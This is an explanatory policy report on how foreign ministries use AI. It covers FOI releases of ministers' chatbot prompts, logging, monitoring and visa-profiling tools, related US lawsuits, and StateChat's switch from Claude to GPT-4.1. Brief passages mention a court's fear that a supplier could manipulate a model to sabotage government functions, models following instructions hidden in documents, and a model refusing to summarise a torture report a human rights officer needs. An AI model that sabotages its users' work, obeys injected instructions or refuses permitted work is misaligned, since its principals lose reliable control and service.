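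In January 2025 somebody asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The department refused in February because the export mixed official and personal conversations, and separating them in the file of technical data would have cost more than the legal limit of £600, or 24 hours of work (DSIT, *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). It suggested asking for only the official prompts and responses in plain text. It received that request the same day and released them on 11 March (DSIT, *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025).

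The request came from *New Scientist*. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience and what "antimatter" meant. These questions were not very sensitive, but a minister's questions to a chatbot had not been made public before. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that earlier requests for search histories had failed because a search doesn't produce new information.

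A foreign ministry could withhold many of its prompts, since British law has exemptions for national security and international relations, but staff would still have to find and review them. This work may grow because people now use AI to write freedom of information requests. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports that such requests are becoming more numerous and more complex. Keeping official and personal use in separate accounts would at least avoid the problem that delayed the release of Kyle's prompts.

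An authority can release only the records it still holds. The ICO deletes its own prompts and responses in Microsoft's assistant after seven days, according to its *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A fixed period like this is legitimate if the authority first archives anything important, but deleting material to block an information request it has already received is an offence. The UK Government's *Using AI to manage the digital heap* notes that UK departments must also record why they keep or dispose of information, so a ministry should be able to explain a seven-day limit.

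### Does the EU AI Act require these logs?

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. These must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

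Under the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). Six months would not have been enough in the tariff case.

EU lawmakers planned to start these duties in August 2026 but postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the duties from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include visas and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Older high-risk systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

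The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drafting cables, translating press reports or searching an archive, so the Act requires no logs for most of a foreign ministry's tools. The list does include some consular work. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* counts four high-risk uses in that field, and *High risk AI systems*, from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, gives automated processing of visa applications as an example.

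A tool that only translates an applicant's documents would probably be exempt. The Act makes an exception for some tools that don't significantly affect a decision, and its recitals mention the translation of initial documents as preparatory work. If the tool also flagged contradictions in the applicant's story, a ministry would find it much harder to claim the exception.

The Act also excludes systems that governments use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A tool that only analyses threats to embassies might qualify, but a general chatbot that also answers questions about travel expenses presumably would not, although it isn't high-risk anyway. Verfassungsblog warns that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, so a ministry that relies on the exclusion for a visa-screening tool is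 taking a legal risk.

### What a full log costs

Storage is a small part of the cost of logging. If AI helped with all 6,300 of the State Department's daily cables and each log entry took 200 kilobytes, a year of entries would come to about 460 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

Espionage is a more serious problem. An archive shows what diplomats reported, but a log also shows what they asked, which drafts they rejected and what they didn't know. Kurbalija's warning that months of prompts reveal a country's positions applies to the ministry's own log as much as to a foreign chatbot's servers. If an officer pastes in a classified paragraph by mistake, the log also keeps a copy until somebody removes it.

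Staff also have reasons to worry about logging. In one of the US National Archives' scenarios, a security department investigating an employee for suspected misuse of resources pulls the record of their AI use. That may be justified, but the same data would let a manager see who needs help with basic grammar, or how many minutes a superior spent on each clearance.

The effect on candour is harder to judge. A good officer might ask the tool for the weakest point in the government's position. If the question could surface in a leak, a lawsuit or a newspaper, the officer may not ask it, or may ask ChatGPT on a private phone, where the ministry has no log. Kyle's case makes the fear of disclosure reasonable, although one release doesn't show how many officials have changed their habits. Officials still write plenty of frank emails, even though the law may force them to disclose what they write.

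These drawbacks are a good reason not to keep everything forever where many people can read it, but a weaker reason not to log at all, because the ministry needs a log to find the other cables with the same error.

### Protecting the log

The first step is to limit access to the logs. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends defining who can read them and under what conditions. A ministry could require an investigator to give a written reason and get a second person's approval before opening the text of a prompt, and have the system record each time this happens. Line managers would have no access. The ministry could also tell staff in advance that it will use the logs to trace errors and investigate security incidents but not to rate their work.

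The ministry can limit what one break-in exposes by keeping the technical fields, such as time and model version, in one system and the prompts and outputs in another, encrypted with a different key. Engineers could then count the cables that used a particular instruction set without reading any of them. The people who run the tool should not be able to edit its log, because they might want to hide their own mistakes.

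A tamper-evident log reveals later changes. It uses hashes, the same calculation that protects a signed letter. For each new entry, the software calculates the entry's hash and combines it with the previous link in a chain:

linkₙ = hash(hash(entryₙ), linkₙ₋₁)

If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every link from 500 onwards. A person who controls the whole system could recalculate all of them, so each evening the ministry should send the latest link to an outside body such as the audit office. A recalculated chain won't match the audit office's copy. The method can't show whether an entry was complete or true when the software first wrote it.

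The chain also has to remain checkable after the ministry deletes an entry's text. It does, because each link uses only the entry's hash, which the ministry can keep. If a deleted prompt was short, a spy could try to identify it by hashing thousands of likely prompts and comparing the results with the stored hash. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, then deleting that number along with the text.

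### How long is long enough?

The periods in use range from 24 hours for StateChat's prototype to the EU's minimum of six months. None would have been long enough to answer a question that arose after a year. The cable's author may also have changed posts by then, and a successor may be the first to notice that the cable was wrong.

A ministry could reasonably delete unused queries after 30 days. For a cable or brief that went out, it could keep the full entry for about three years, long enough for a successor or an auditor to find a problem. If the text commits the government or reports another government's commitment, the entry should be archived with the text and kept as long as the text is. That is close to the Australian approach. The exact periods are a matter of judgement, and data protection law may require shorter ones for some personal details. Deletion should happen automatically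 on the set date, but when an investigation, lawsuit or information request begins, somebody must be able to stop the deletion of the entries it concerns.

### Who holds the log?

The supplier often holds part of the log, and sometimes all of it. When a minister uses ChatGPT, the conversation is stored on OpenAI's servers, and in Kyle's case the department had to work from the company's export format. A tool that combines several companies' products, as StateChat did in March 2025 with Palantir, OpenAI and Microsoft, may leave records with each of them.

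A ministry has little legal reason to collect these traces. The EU's six-month rule covers only logs under the user's control. Under the US guidance, material that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains doesn't necessarily count as received by the agency. A ministry that leaves its log with the supplier may therefore have no duty to keep it, and may be unable to read it when it needs to.

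A complete log entry needs information from both the supplier and the ministry. The supplier knows which model version answered and whether a filter blocked something, but not what the officer changed afterwards or who approved the cable. The supplier should therefore send its part of the entry with each answer, and the ministry should add the rest. The contract should require the supplier to report every change of model, limit how long it keeps prompts and confirm that it has deleted them. If the ministry keeps a copy in its own format, it will also still have the log after leaving the supplier.

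Logging is easier to set up once for all tools than separately for each. Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026) reports that the department advises other agencies to build a shared platform that can house several AI products. The department's own platform has supported more than 120 staff-built projects, according to the compiled version of its playbook. If the platform writes the log, a small tool that two officers build for one embassy gets the same entry as StateChat, and logging doesn't depend on the officers remembering to add it.

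A ministry can test its records before a dispute arises. It can pick ten AI-assisted cables from a year ago and ask someone who had no part in them to find the notes, the tool's draft, the sources and the name of the approver for each one.

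## Who can challenge a tool that monitors media or people?

A monitoring tool leaves officials much less to check than an AI-drafted cable does. An official who doubts a sentence in a cable can check the text and, if the logs are good, the sources behind it. A monitoring tool goes through thousands of articles or accounts and passes on a few, and nobody reads the rest. If the tool monitors people, those it harms by mistake are usually outside the ministry and may not know that it exists.

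### From collection to alert

Suppose a neighbour's coastguard has detained a fishing boat, and the ministry wants early warning of further trouble. A monitoring tool might work like this:

1. Collection: software gathers articles and posts from news sites and social media. It misses the harbour radio station and any newspaper whose website blocks it.
2. Preparation: it translates the items and removes duplicates. If 200 newspapers print the same agency story, somebody has to decide whether that counts as one item or 200.
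3. Classification: a model gives each item a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to concern the dispute.
4. Ranking: the software sorts the items by score, often combined with the size of the outlet's audience. A small-town paper that reports new patrol boats may end up below a national columnist who is merely angry.
5. Alert: the duty officer receives everything above a threshold, say 0.8, or a summary of it.

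The officer sees only the last step, so if the first step misses the one newspaper that matters, the result looks the same as it would on a day with little news.

The State Department launched Northstar, its media analytics platform, in spring 2024. MeriTalk quoted Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, as saying that it could take in a million articles a day in over 100 languages, then translate and synthesise them immediately. At a minute per article, one person would need about eight working years to read one day's articles. Blinken said the department's AI did the same with social media, according to The Washington Times (2024). He described it as a resource for public diplomacy officers, who deal with foreign audiences, and did not mention checks on individuals.

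### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose the tool processes 100,000 items and 100 of them are relevant. It detects 90% of the relevant items and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

100 × 0.90 = 90 true alerts

99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998 false alerts

90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4%

The tool classifies 98% of all items correctly, but only about one in 23 of its alerts is right because the items it should flag are so rare. Detectors of AI-written text have the same problem.

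At one minute per alert, the officer needs almost 35 hours to read them all. The officer will skim, and after dismissing 22 alerts in a row will probably dismiss the next one too. The likelier mistake here is to ignore a correct alert, whereas reviewers of AI drafts tend to trust the machine too much.

The ministry can raise the threshold to get fewer false alerts, but the tool will then miss more. Some invented but plausible settings show the trade-off:

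| Threshold | Relevant items found | Relevant items missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Medium (the example above) | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |

The officer will probably prefer the high threshold, because more than a third of the alerts are useful and they take less than three hours to read. But at that threshold the tool misses 40 relevant items, which the officer won't know to complain about because they never appear in the alerts.

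Checking unflagged items at random is not much help. In the medium setting, the 10 missed items are among 97,912 that the tool did not flag, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a one in ten chance of containing any of them. Sampling items that scored just below the threshold is more efficient. The ministry can also ask a press officer at the embassy to note relevant articles without looking at the tool. If the officer notes 20 articles and the tool flagged 15 of them, the tool catches an estimated 75% of relevant articles, though the estimate is rough because the sample is small.

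The ministry needs a check like this if it retrains the model on the officers' reactions. Otherwise, the model will learn only from items it already flags and will keep missing the same kinds of articles.

### When the tool picks out people

The same software can sort people if it groups posts or files by person and scores each person. Someone wrongly flagged this way can be denied a visa, whereas a false alert about an article wastes a minute of an officer's time.

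At the rates above, a check of 100,000 visa applicants would correctly flag 90 people and wrongly flag 1,998. A ministry could defend that if a flag only meant that an officer looked at the file again the same afternoon. It would be much harder to defend if the flag caused a long delay, or if that officer treated it as evidence.

### The Dutch visa profiles

The Dutch foreign ministry has used a profiling system since 2015 to calculate risk scores for short-stay visa applicants, according to DutchNews' *NL uses potentially biased algorithm for visa applications* (2023). The report drew on an investigation by the newspaper *NRC* and the journalism group Lighthouse Reports. The system had profiled millions of applicants by nationality, gender and age. Those it rated high risk automatically went onto an "intensive track", which could mean long delays and made a refusal more likely, according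 to DutchNews' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023).

The ministry's data protection officer had recommended dropping the system, but the ministry kept using it. Lighthouse Reports obtained leaked documents showing that officials warned of ethnic profiling while the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, was promising reform after accounts of racism among the ministry's staff.

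The ministry defended the system on grounds of speed. In *“Be careful with this visa application” warns the algorithm*, a summary of the Dutch coverage, the blogger Rob V. writes that the ministry argued it would need many more officials without the system, because applications had risen sharply while staff numbers had fallen. In the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, the ministry describes the result as advice to help the deciding officer estimate how thorough the preliminary examination should be.

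It matters that an officer makes the final decision, but a profile can still appear to confirm itself, because a more thorough examination finds more problems. Suppose two nationalities each send 1,000 applications, and 50 in each group contain something serious, such as a forged bank statement. Officers examine the first group intensively and find 40 of these. They examine the second group quickly and find 15. In the records, the first nationality now looks almost three times as risky, although both groups had the same number of serious problems. If the ministry builds next year's profiles from these records, the first group will stay on the intensive track.

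The Dutch tool compares applications with similar past ones, so it is exposed to this problem unless the ministry corrects for it. The ministry could do so by giving a random sample of low-risk applications the same intensive examination.

In May 2023 the Dutch data protection authority summoned Hoekstra to explain the system in person. A summons doesn't decide whether profiling is lawful, but the authority has stronger powers, including fines. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines Ministry of Foreign Affairs 565K euros for GDPR violations* reports that it fined the same ministry €565,000 over a different problem. Unauthorised people could have read and changed visa files, and the ministry had not properly told applicants who else received their data.

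### AI and visa holders' social media in the United States

In early 2025 the State Department began an initiative called "Catch and Revoke" to find visa holders whose visas it might cancel. According to the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) that the United Auto Workers and two other unions filed against the government, the department uses AI to help review the online posts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The unions base this claim on a March 2025 report by the news site Axios, and no court has yet ruled on whether it is true.

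The social media checks themselves are better documented because the department announced them. They covered all applicants for student and exchange visas from June 2025, and the department added skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families that December. The department told student and exchange applicants to make their profiles public. In a pilot for people travelling to Harvard, consular officers had to consider whether a private account or no online presence counted against an applicant's credibility. An applicant who deletes an account for fear of a joke being misread may therefore arouse suspicion.

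The best evidence of how a flag can lead to an arrest comes from a trial in Massachusetts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026), a ruling in a related case, summarises the findings. Homeland Security investigators received about 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, an anonymous site that profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of them. More senior officials approved nearly all the names that reached them, and the Massachusetts judge, William Young, called the review "essentially frictionless".

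The official whose office wrote the reports had received no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". A senior State Department official who recommended action to Secretary of State Marco Rubio had no guidance on what counted as antisemitism, although the department has a web page that defines it.

Several people reviewed each name in this process, but they rejected almost none after the first selection. Nobody could have measured a false alarm rate either, because there was no definition of which alarms were false. An AI tool that supplied the names would have the same problem and affect many more people.

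### What the courts have decided

Three lawsuits relate to the reviews. The table draws on the California ruling and on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summaries and dockets for *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* and *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*.

| Case | Rulings | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
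| AAUP v. Rubio (Massachusetts) | The government's practice of detaining and deporting people for pro-Palestinian speech violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech (September 2025). The court declared the policy void (January 2026). | Both sides have appealed. The judge refused to suspend most of the judgment in the meantime. |
| Stanford Daily v. Rubio (California) | Two legal provisions on revoking visas and deporting people are unconstitutional when the government applies them to protected speech (August 2026). | The plaintiffs are entitled to a declaration to that effect. |
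| UAW v. State Department (New York) | The unions have the right to sue, and the court can hear the case (October 2026). | The court has not decided whether the surveillance is lawful, and has ordered no remedy. |

Only the New York case directly challenges the use of AI. The other two concern what the government did to people because of their speech, however it found them. Better technology would not have cured that violation, and a tool that found every critical post without error would have made it more thorough.

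The government disputes much of the unions' account. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, its lawyers, Clayton and Jude (2026), argue that the unions have combined press reports, public statements and a handful of cases into a single programme that doesn't exist. They deny that the State Department checks the social media of all visa holders. They also quote a March 2025 cable that lets an officer revoke a visa only on "particularized information" that the person is ineligible under specific provisions of the law, not on suspicion. They point out that no surveillance technology or screening programme had identified the three permanent residents whose cases the unions describe.

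The last point is consistent with the trial evidence about Canary Mission, and it means nobody has publicly shown that AI led to those arrests. The cable is a weaker defence. It sets a sensible standard for consular officers, but a senior official agreed in testimony that the law lets the department revoke a visa "for any reason". The Massachusetts findings show that officials in Washington acted on little more than political speech.

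The reviews have affected people nobody has flagged. Of the 257 noncitizens who answered the United Auto Workers' survey, 217 had changed their social media activity. Those who answered may have been more worried than most, but noncitizen students at *The Stanford Daily* also quit the newspaper or asked it to remove their articles. Femia (2026), writing for the digital rights group that represents the unions, argues in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* that nobody should have to choose between speaking freely and protecting their immigration status. Self-censorship also makes monitoring less useful, because people with something to hide have the strongest reason to delete it.

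### What public registers reveal

People can't object to a tool they have never heard of. Several governments publish registers of the AI they use, which show some of what foreign ministries are doing.

The US inventories are the most useful for finding out what exists. In its January 2025 inventory, the State Department (2025) listed models that forecast wars and mass killings, and a system that scans daily for signs of burning. The forecasting entry gives the types of model, such as neural networks, but not how often the forecasts are right. The inventory appeared shortly before "Catch and Revoke" began, so it can't show whether the department would have listed the AI reviews. US agencies may also leave national security systems out of their inventories.

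Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. A visa tool would normally fit that description, but a tool that summarises the foreign press for diplomats would not. Departments can also withhold information if publishing it would damage national security. An outsider who finds no published record therefore can't tell whether a foreign ministry has no such tool, has one outside the standard's scope, or is keeping one secret.

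The Dutch register gives more detail about the visa tool than either of these would require for a press digest. According to the entry, the ministry compares applicants with profiles and gives the result to an officer. But the data protection assessment is not public. The entry states in one place that the human rights assessment "is implemented" and in another that it will follow, so the ministry may still have been working on it. The internal advice to stop became public through a leak.

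The EU's AI Act will do little to change this. It requires the registration of high-risk systems, but those used for migration and border control will go into a non-public section of the EU database, which regulators can read but applicants and journalists can't.

Some of this secrecy has good reasons. If a ministry published the exact signs its visa tool flags, a smuggler could coach applicants to avoid them. That risk doesn't justify hiding that the tool exists, whether it uses nationality, or how often it is wrong.

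### Who can object, and with what?

The analyst who reads the alerts is the first person who can object. For media monitoring, the analyst needs a link to each original article, a way to mark an alert as wrong, and permission to search the items the tool did not flag. The ministry should count the alerts that analysts reject, because a supplier who receives the corrections may retrain the model without telling anyone how many there were. US diplomats can also use the State Department's Dissent Channel, but it exists for serious disagreements about policy and would be a cumbersome way to report a bad alert.

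The Dutch data protection officer had inside knowledge and a formal role but could not stop the visa profiling. A ministry could give such an officer a veto, but then an unelected adviser could overrule a minister who answers to parliament. A better rule would require the minister to reply to the advice in writing and send both documents to the regulator. The minister could still keep the tool, but would have to give reasons to somebody outside the ministry.

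The person affected usually has legal rights but little information. According to the *Privacy statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, people can ask the Dutch ministry what data it holds about them, have mistakes corrected or object to how it uses that data. Under EU law, an applicant who is refused a short-stay visa can also appeal. But an applicant whom the profile has put on the slow track has not been refused, so they have nothing to appeal yet.

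Challenging such a tool is harder in the United States. Clayton and Jude cite a 2026 appeals court ruling that a noncitizen facing deportation must generally raise constitutional objections in the immigration system first, and can take them to a federal appeals court only after a final order. In the Massachusetts case, Young let academic associations sue in an ordinary court because they were not challenging their own deportation, so an association may get a hearing sooner than a detained student.

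Before deciding against someone, a ministry could make it easier for them to object by telling them which post or document raised a doubt. Someone who shares a name with a wanted person could then clear up the mistake quickly. Officials may fear that this would warn the few who are dangerous. That concern justifies delaying the notice during a criminal investigation, but not delaying it for every student whose post a translation tool may have misread.

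Regulators and auditors can examine material that a court or newspaper may never see. An auditor with security clearance could take 500 flagged people and 500 unflagged ones, remove the scores, and have experienced officers reassess them all. This would measure false alarms and could show whether one nationality gets more of them, but 500 unflagged cases might be too few to find rare misses.

Courts can order a government to stop, but they are slow. The Massachusetts judgment that voided the policy came ten months after the lawsuit, and in New York the unions needed almost a year just to establish that they could sue. Part of the Massachusetts judgment also protects only people who were members of one of two academic associations between March and September 2025. For them, a court must presume that any harmful change to their immigration status was retaliation. AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks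 Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* celebrates this protection for its members, but a student who belonged to neither association can't rely on it. The New York ruling could still help others, because people under secret monitoring often can't prove that a tool selected them, while an organisation may be able to show that its members have stopped speaking.

Legislators can demand answers and withhold money, but they have to know what to ask. In the Dutch case, journalists gave them that information, and in Britain a legal challenge helped end the use of a tool that sorted visa applications. A ministry shouldn't depend on leaks or lawsuits to discover its own mistakes. It could publish each year how many people a tool flagged, how many of those flags an officer confirmed without seeing the score, and how many objections succeeded. None of these figures would identify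 anyone or help a smuggler. A member of parliament could use the first two to work out what share of the tool's flags are right.

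## What happens when the supplier or model has to change?

A ministry may want a new model because the old one flags the wrong people, or because a better one has come out. It may also have to give up a model it has no complaint about. In March 2026 the State Department removed Anthropic's model, Claude, from StateChat because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the military use of AI.

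### How StateChat lost Claude

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

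On Friday 27 February President Trump directed the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes the State Department's memo to staff: "For now, StateChat will use GPT4.1 from OpenAI." GPT4.1 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*. The department asked employees who had built customised assistants on Claude to move to another approved model by 6 March, one week after the directive.

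The new model had less information about recent events. Claude's training data ran to June 2025, an anonymous source told Nextgov/FCW, while GPT-4.1's stopped in May 2024. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* puts the gap at 13 months. In that time Bashar al-Assad fell from power in Syria and Germany got a new chancellor. GPT-4.1 might therefore draft a note on Syria as if Assad still ruled. The search step can still give the model a cable from last week from the department's own archive, so the risk is greatest when an officer asks for a draft without any documents.

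The two sides gave different reasons for the break, none of them about how well Claude drafted cables. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump called this an attempt to "strong-arm" the government, and the Pentagon insisted that it could put products it had bought to any lawful use. The State Department's spokesperson cited only the president's direction.

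### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, which rest on different laws and have so far had opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government-wide ban on Anthropic and one of the Pentagon's designations of the company as a "supply chain risk" were unlawful. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026), Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it proper notice and failed to follow established procedures. She also noted that the government was discussing the use of a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, in sensitive settings, which was inconsistent with the claim that the company was a saboteur. (In June the government had used export controls to restrict Mythos and another new model for a few weeks.) The government won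 on some points, including the claims against agencies that had taken no action under the ban. Lin also accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

An appeals court in Washington upheld a separate Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security functions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,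 thought in late November that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while civilian agencies can buy it. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a new model to its government platform in September. Neither ruling requires the State Department to resume using Claude.

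The March memo appears to be the latest public information about which model StateChat uses, and the words "for now" suggest that the department expected to change models again. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reports that the GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies in August, but through ChatGPT Enterprise, a different product. StateChat may have moved to a newer model since March or may still run on GPT-4.1.

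### What the speed shows and what it hides

The department made the change in about a week, which suggests that StateChat was not built around Claude alone. A year earlier the tool had run on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud, so the department was probably returning to a supplier it had already approved and connected. The compiled version of the State Department's playbook also lists four major AI laboratories as partners. A ministry that has used only one supplier would probably take longer. StateChat's security authorisation took about a year, and a new supplier might need months of review before its model could be used on diplomatic cables.

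The pace was also partly a choice. According to Free Malaysia Today, Trump had announced a six-month phase-out for agencies that used Anthropic's products. A department that took all six months would have reached its deadline on 27 August, the day of Lin's ruling, and could have run both models side by side until then. Officials may well have felt that a presidential directive left no room for delay, but there was no technical reason to finish in a week.

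A quick switch doesn't show whether the new model did the work as well. Neither Nextgov/FCW nor Defense One mentions a comparison of the two models before the change. The department's large user survey can't provide one, because it ran from 26 August to 26 September 2025, according to Smith, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 three days after it closed. The user total for June 2026 suggests that the change didn't make large numbers of people stop using the tool, but staff who needed to search cables may have had no alternative.

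Some of the work also fell on people outside the technical team. If 500 employees each spent four hours rebuilding an assistant, the change would have taken 2,000 hours of their time. Readers cannot tell from the announcement that Claude was no longer available how many assistants worked properly afterwards.

### What a new model breaks

**Prompts.** The ministry's hidden instructions were tuned to the old model, often by trial and error, and the same text can have a different effect on a new one. One model might ignore the instruction to "prefer firm, active verbs" from the tariff cable most of the time, while another follows it strictly and turns every "could" into "will".

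A **customised assistant** is usually a saved set of instructions with reference documents attached. An officer might have one that turns visitor lists into protocol notes. The instructions are easy to copy if the officer can still open them. The settings, the links to other systems and the small corrections made over several months are harder to move, and the officer who made them may have left for another post.

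**Search indexes.** The software that converts passages into lists of numbers is itself a model, called an embedding model, and each one uses its own numbering. Suppose the old one represents a passage about the tariff as (0.8, 0.6) and an officer's question about it as (0.6, 0.8). The software measures how close they are by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

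That is close to the maximum of 1, so the search finds the passage. Now the ministry changes the embedding model, which represents the same question as (−0.6, 0.8), but it keeps the old index:

0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The passage disappears from the results although nobody deleted it. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the problem is the same. The ministry has to convert the whole archive again with the new embedding model before the switch. Knowing this in advance is harder than covering the cost, which is low. Ten years of cables at the State Department's rate of 6,300 a day come to about 23 million. At five passages per cable, 300 tokens per passage and an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, the conversion would cost about $3,450.

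Search can get worse even if a ministry keeps its embedding model and changes only the model that writes the answers. Many tools also use the writing model to turn an official's question into search terms, and a new model may produce different ones.

Models and their suppliers' filters differ in what they refuse. One model might refuse to summarise a report on torture that a human rights officer needs, while another might summarise it but be more likely to follow instructions hidden in a document. The ministry also has to repeat its tests for political leanings, because a different developer trained the new model.

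A security approval covers a particular system in a particular place. If the new model runs in a cloud that the ministry has already approved, the extra review may be short. If not, the ministry may have to either wait for approval or use a weaker model that already has it.

Reviewers may catch fewer errors in the weeks after a change, even if the new model makes no more of them, because their habits were formed on the old one. For example, after a year with one tool, a good officer knows that it muddles dates but is reliable on names. The new tool may do the opposite, and the officer will keep checking the dates.

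### A gateway between the tool and its models

The main engineering defence is a model gateway. Without one, StateChat's developers would write each function in the format of a particular supplier and would have to rewrite them all when that supplier left. With a gateway, a request to draft a cable might travel like this:

1. The tool sends the request in the ministry's own format, labelled "cable drafting".
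2. The gateway looks up which model currently handles that kind of work.
3. It adds the version of the hidden instructions that staff have tested with that model, and converts everything into the supplier's format.
4. The supplier's model returns a draft, which the gateway converts back.
5. The gateway writes the log entry, including the model version, and passes the draft to the officer.

To change models, an engineer edits the table used in step 2. If a supplier's service fails, the gateway can send requests to another approved model automatically.

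The State Department seems to have built something like this. MeriTalk's *state dept releases genai playbook* quotes the playbook on "secure APIs to generative AI models" (an API is an interface that lets one program use another). Smith lists a developer environment called Prompter API. Neither account describes how requests reach a particular model, so it isn't clear how much this design contributed to the quick change in March.

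*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform added OpenAI's and Starshield AI's chatbots to Google's in August 2026, and that an official said the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock". Staff can therefore switch if one product disappears, but they can still become locked in to any of the three suppliers. For example, users can build customised assistants inside ChatGPT, and someone who has built twenty of them may be nearly as tied to OpenAI as if it were the only supplier.

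A gateway converts formats, but it can't make two models behave alike. The ministry can also become locked into the gateway itself if a supplier owns it and keeps the prompts and logs in a proprietary format. A ministry that buys a gateway should therefore be able to export everything stored in it.

Three other measures make the gateway useful. The ministry should keep its prompts, customised assistants and test tasks in its own files, with a record of every change. It should have a second model approved and connected before it needs one. And when it can choose when to switch, it should run the two models in parallel for a few weeks. The old model still answers the officer, while the new one answers the same request without showing the officer its answer, and staff compare a sample of the pairs. This costs roughly twice as much per request, so the ministry might do it for one request in twenty.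 It also creates a second set of sensitive drafts, which need the same protection as the first.

A ministry can run the old and new models in parallel only while it still has access to the old one. After a sudden ban, it can compare the new model only with the old answers it has saved, which is another reason to keep a test set with the old model's results.

### A regression test of 200 tasks

Suppose a ministry has 200 test tasks, and each has a pass mark that experts agreed in advance. It gives them to the old model and its proposed replacement:

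| Tasks | Old model passes | New model passes | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 drafting | 110 (92%) | 112 (93%) | +2 |
| 40 translation | 37 (93%) | 37 (93%) | 0 |
| 40 search | 37 (93%) | 21 (53%) | −16 |
| All 200 | 184 (92%) | 170 (85%) | −14 |

The new model is as good as the old one at drafting and translation, but it fails almost half the search tasks, which accounts for the whole fall from 92% to 85%. A manager who sees only the totals might make the mistake of accepting that fall to get a lower price or meet an urgent deadline.

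Users might not notice if the new tool is worse at searches. If 80% of their requests are for drafts, 10% for translations and 10% for searches, the share of requests that succeed falls only from about 92% to 89%. Most officers would find the new tool as good as the old one. But those who asked about old cables would get fluent answers with documents missing, and reviewers are least likely to catch that kind of error.

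The gain of two in drafting means very little. The new model might have passed eight tasks that the old one failed and failed six that the old one passed, a split that could easily be luck. In search, the new model might have failed 17 tasks that the old one passed and passed one that the old one failed. If the two were equally good, a split that lopsided in the old model's favour would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

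Equal scores can also hide a change. Both models failed three translation tasks, but the old one may have failed on legal Arabic and the new one on Russian. The ministry should also read the failed translations.

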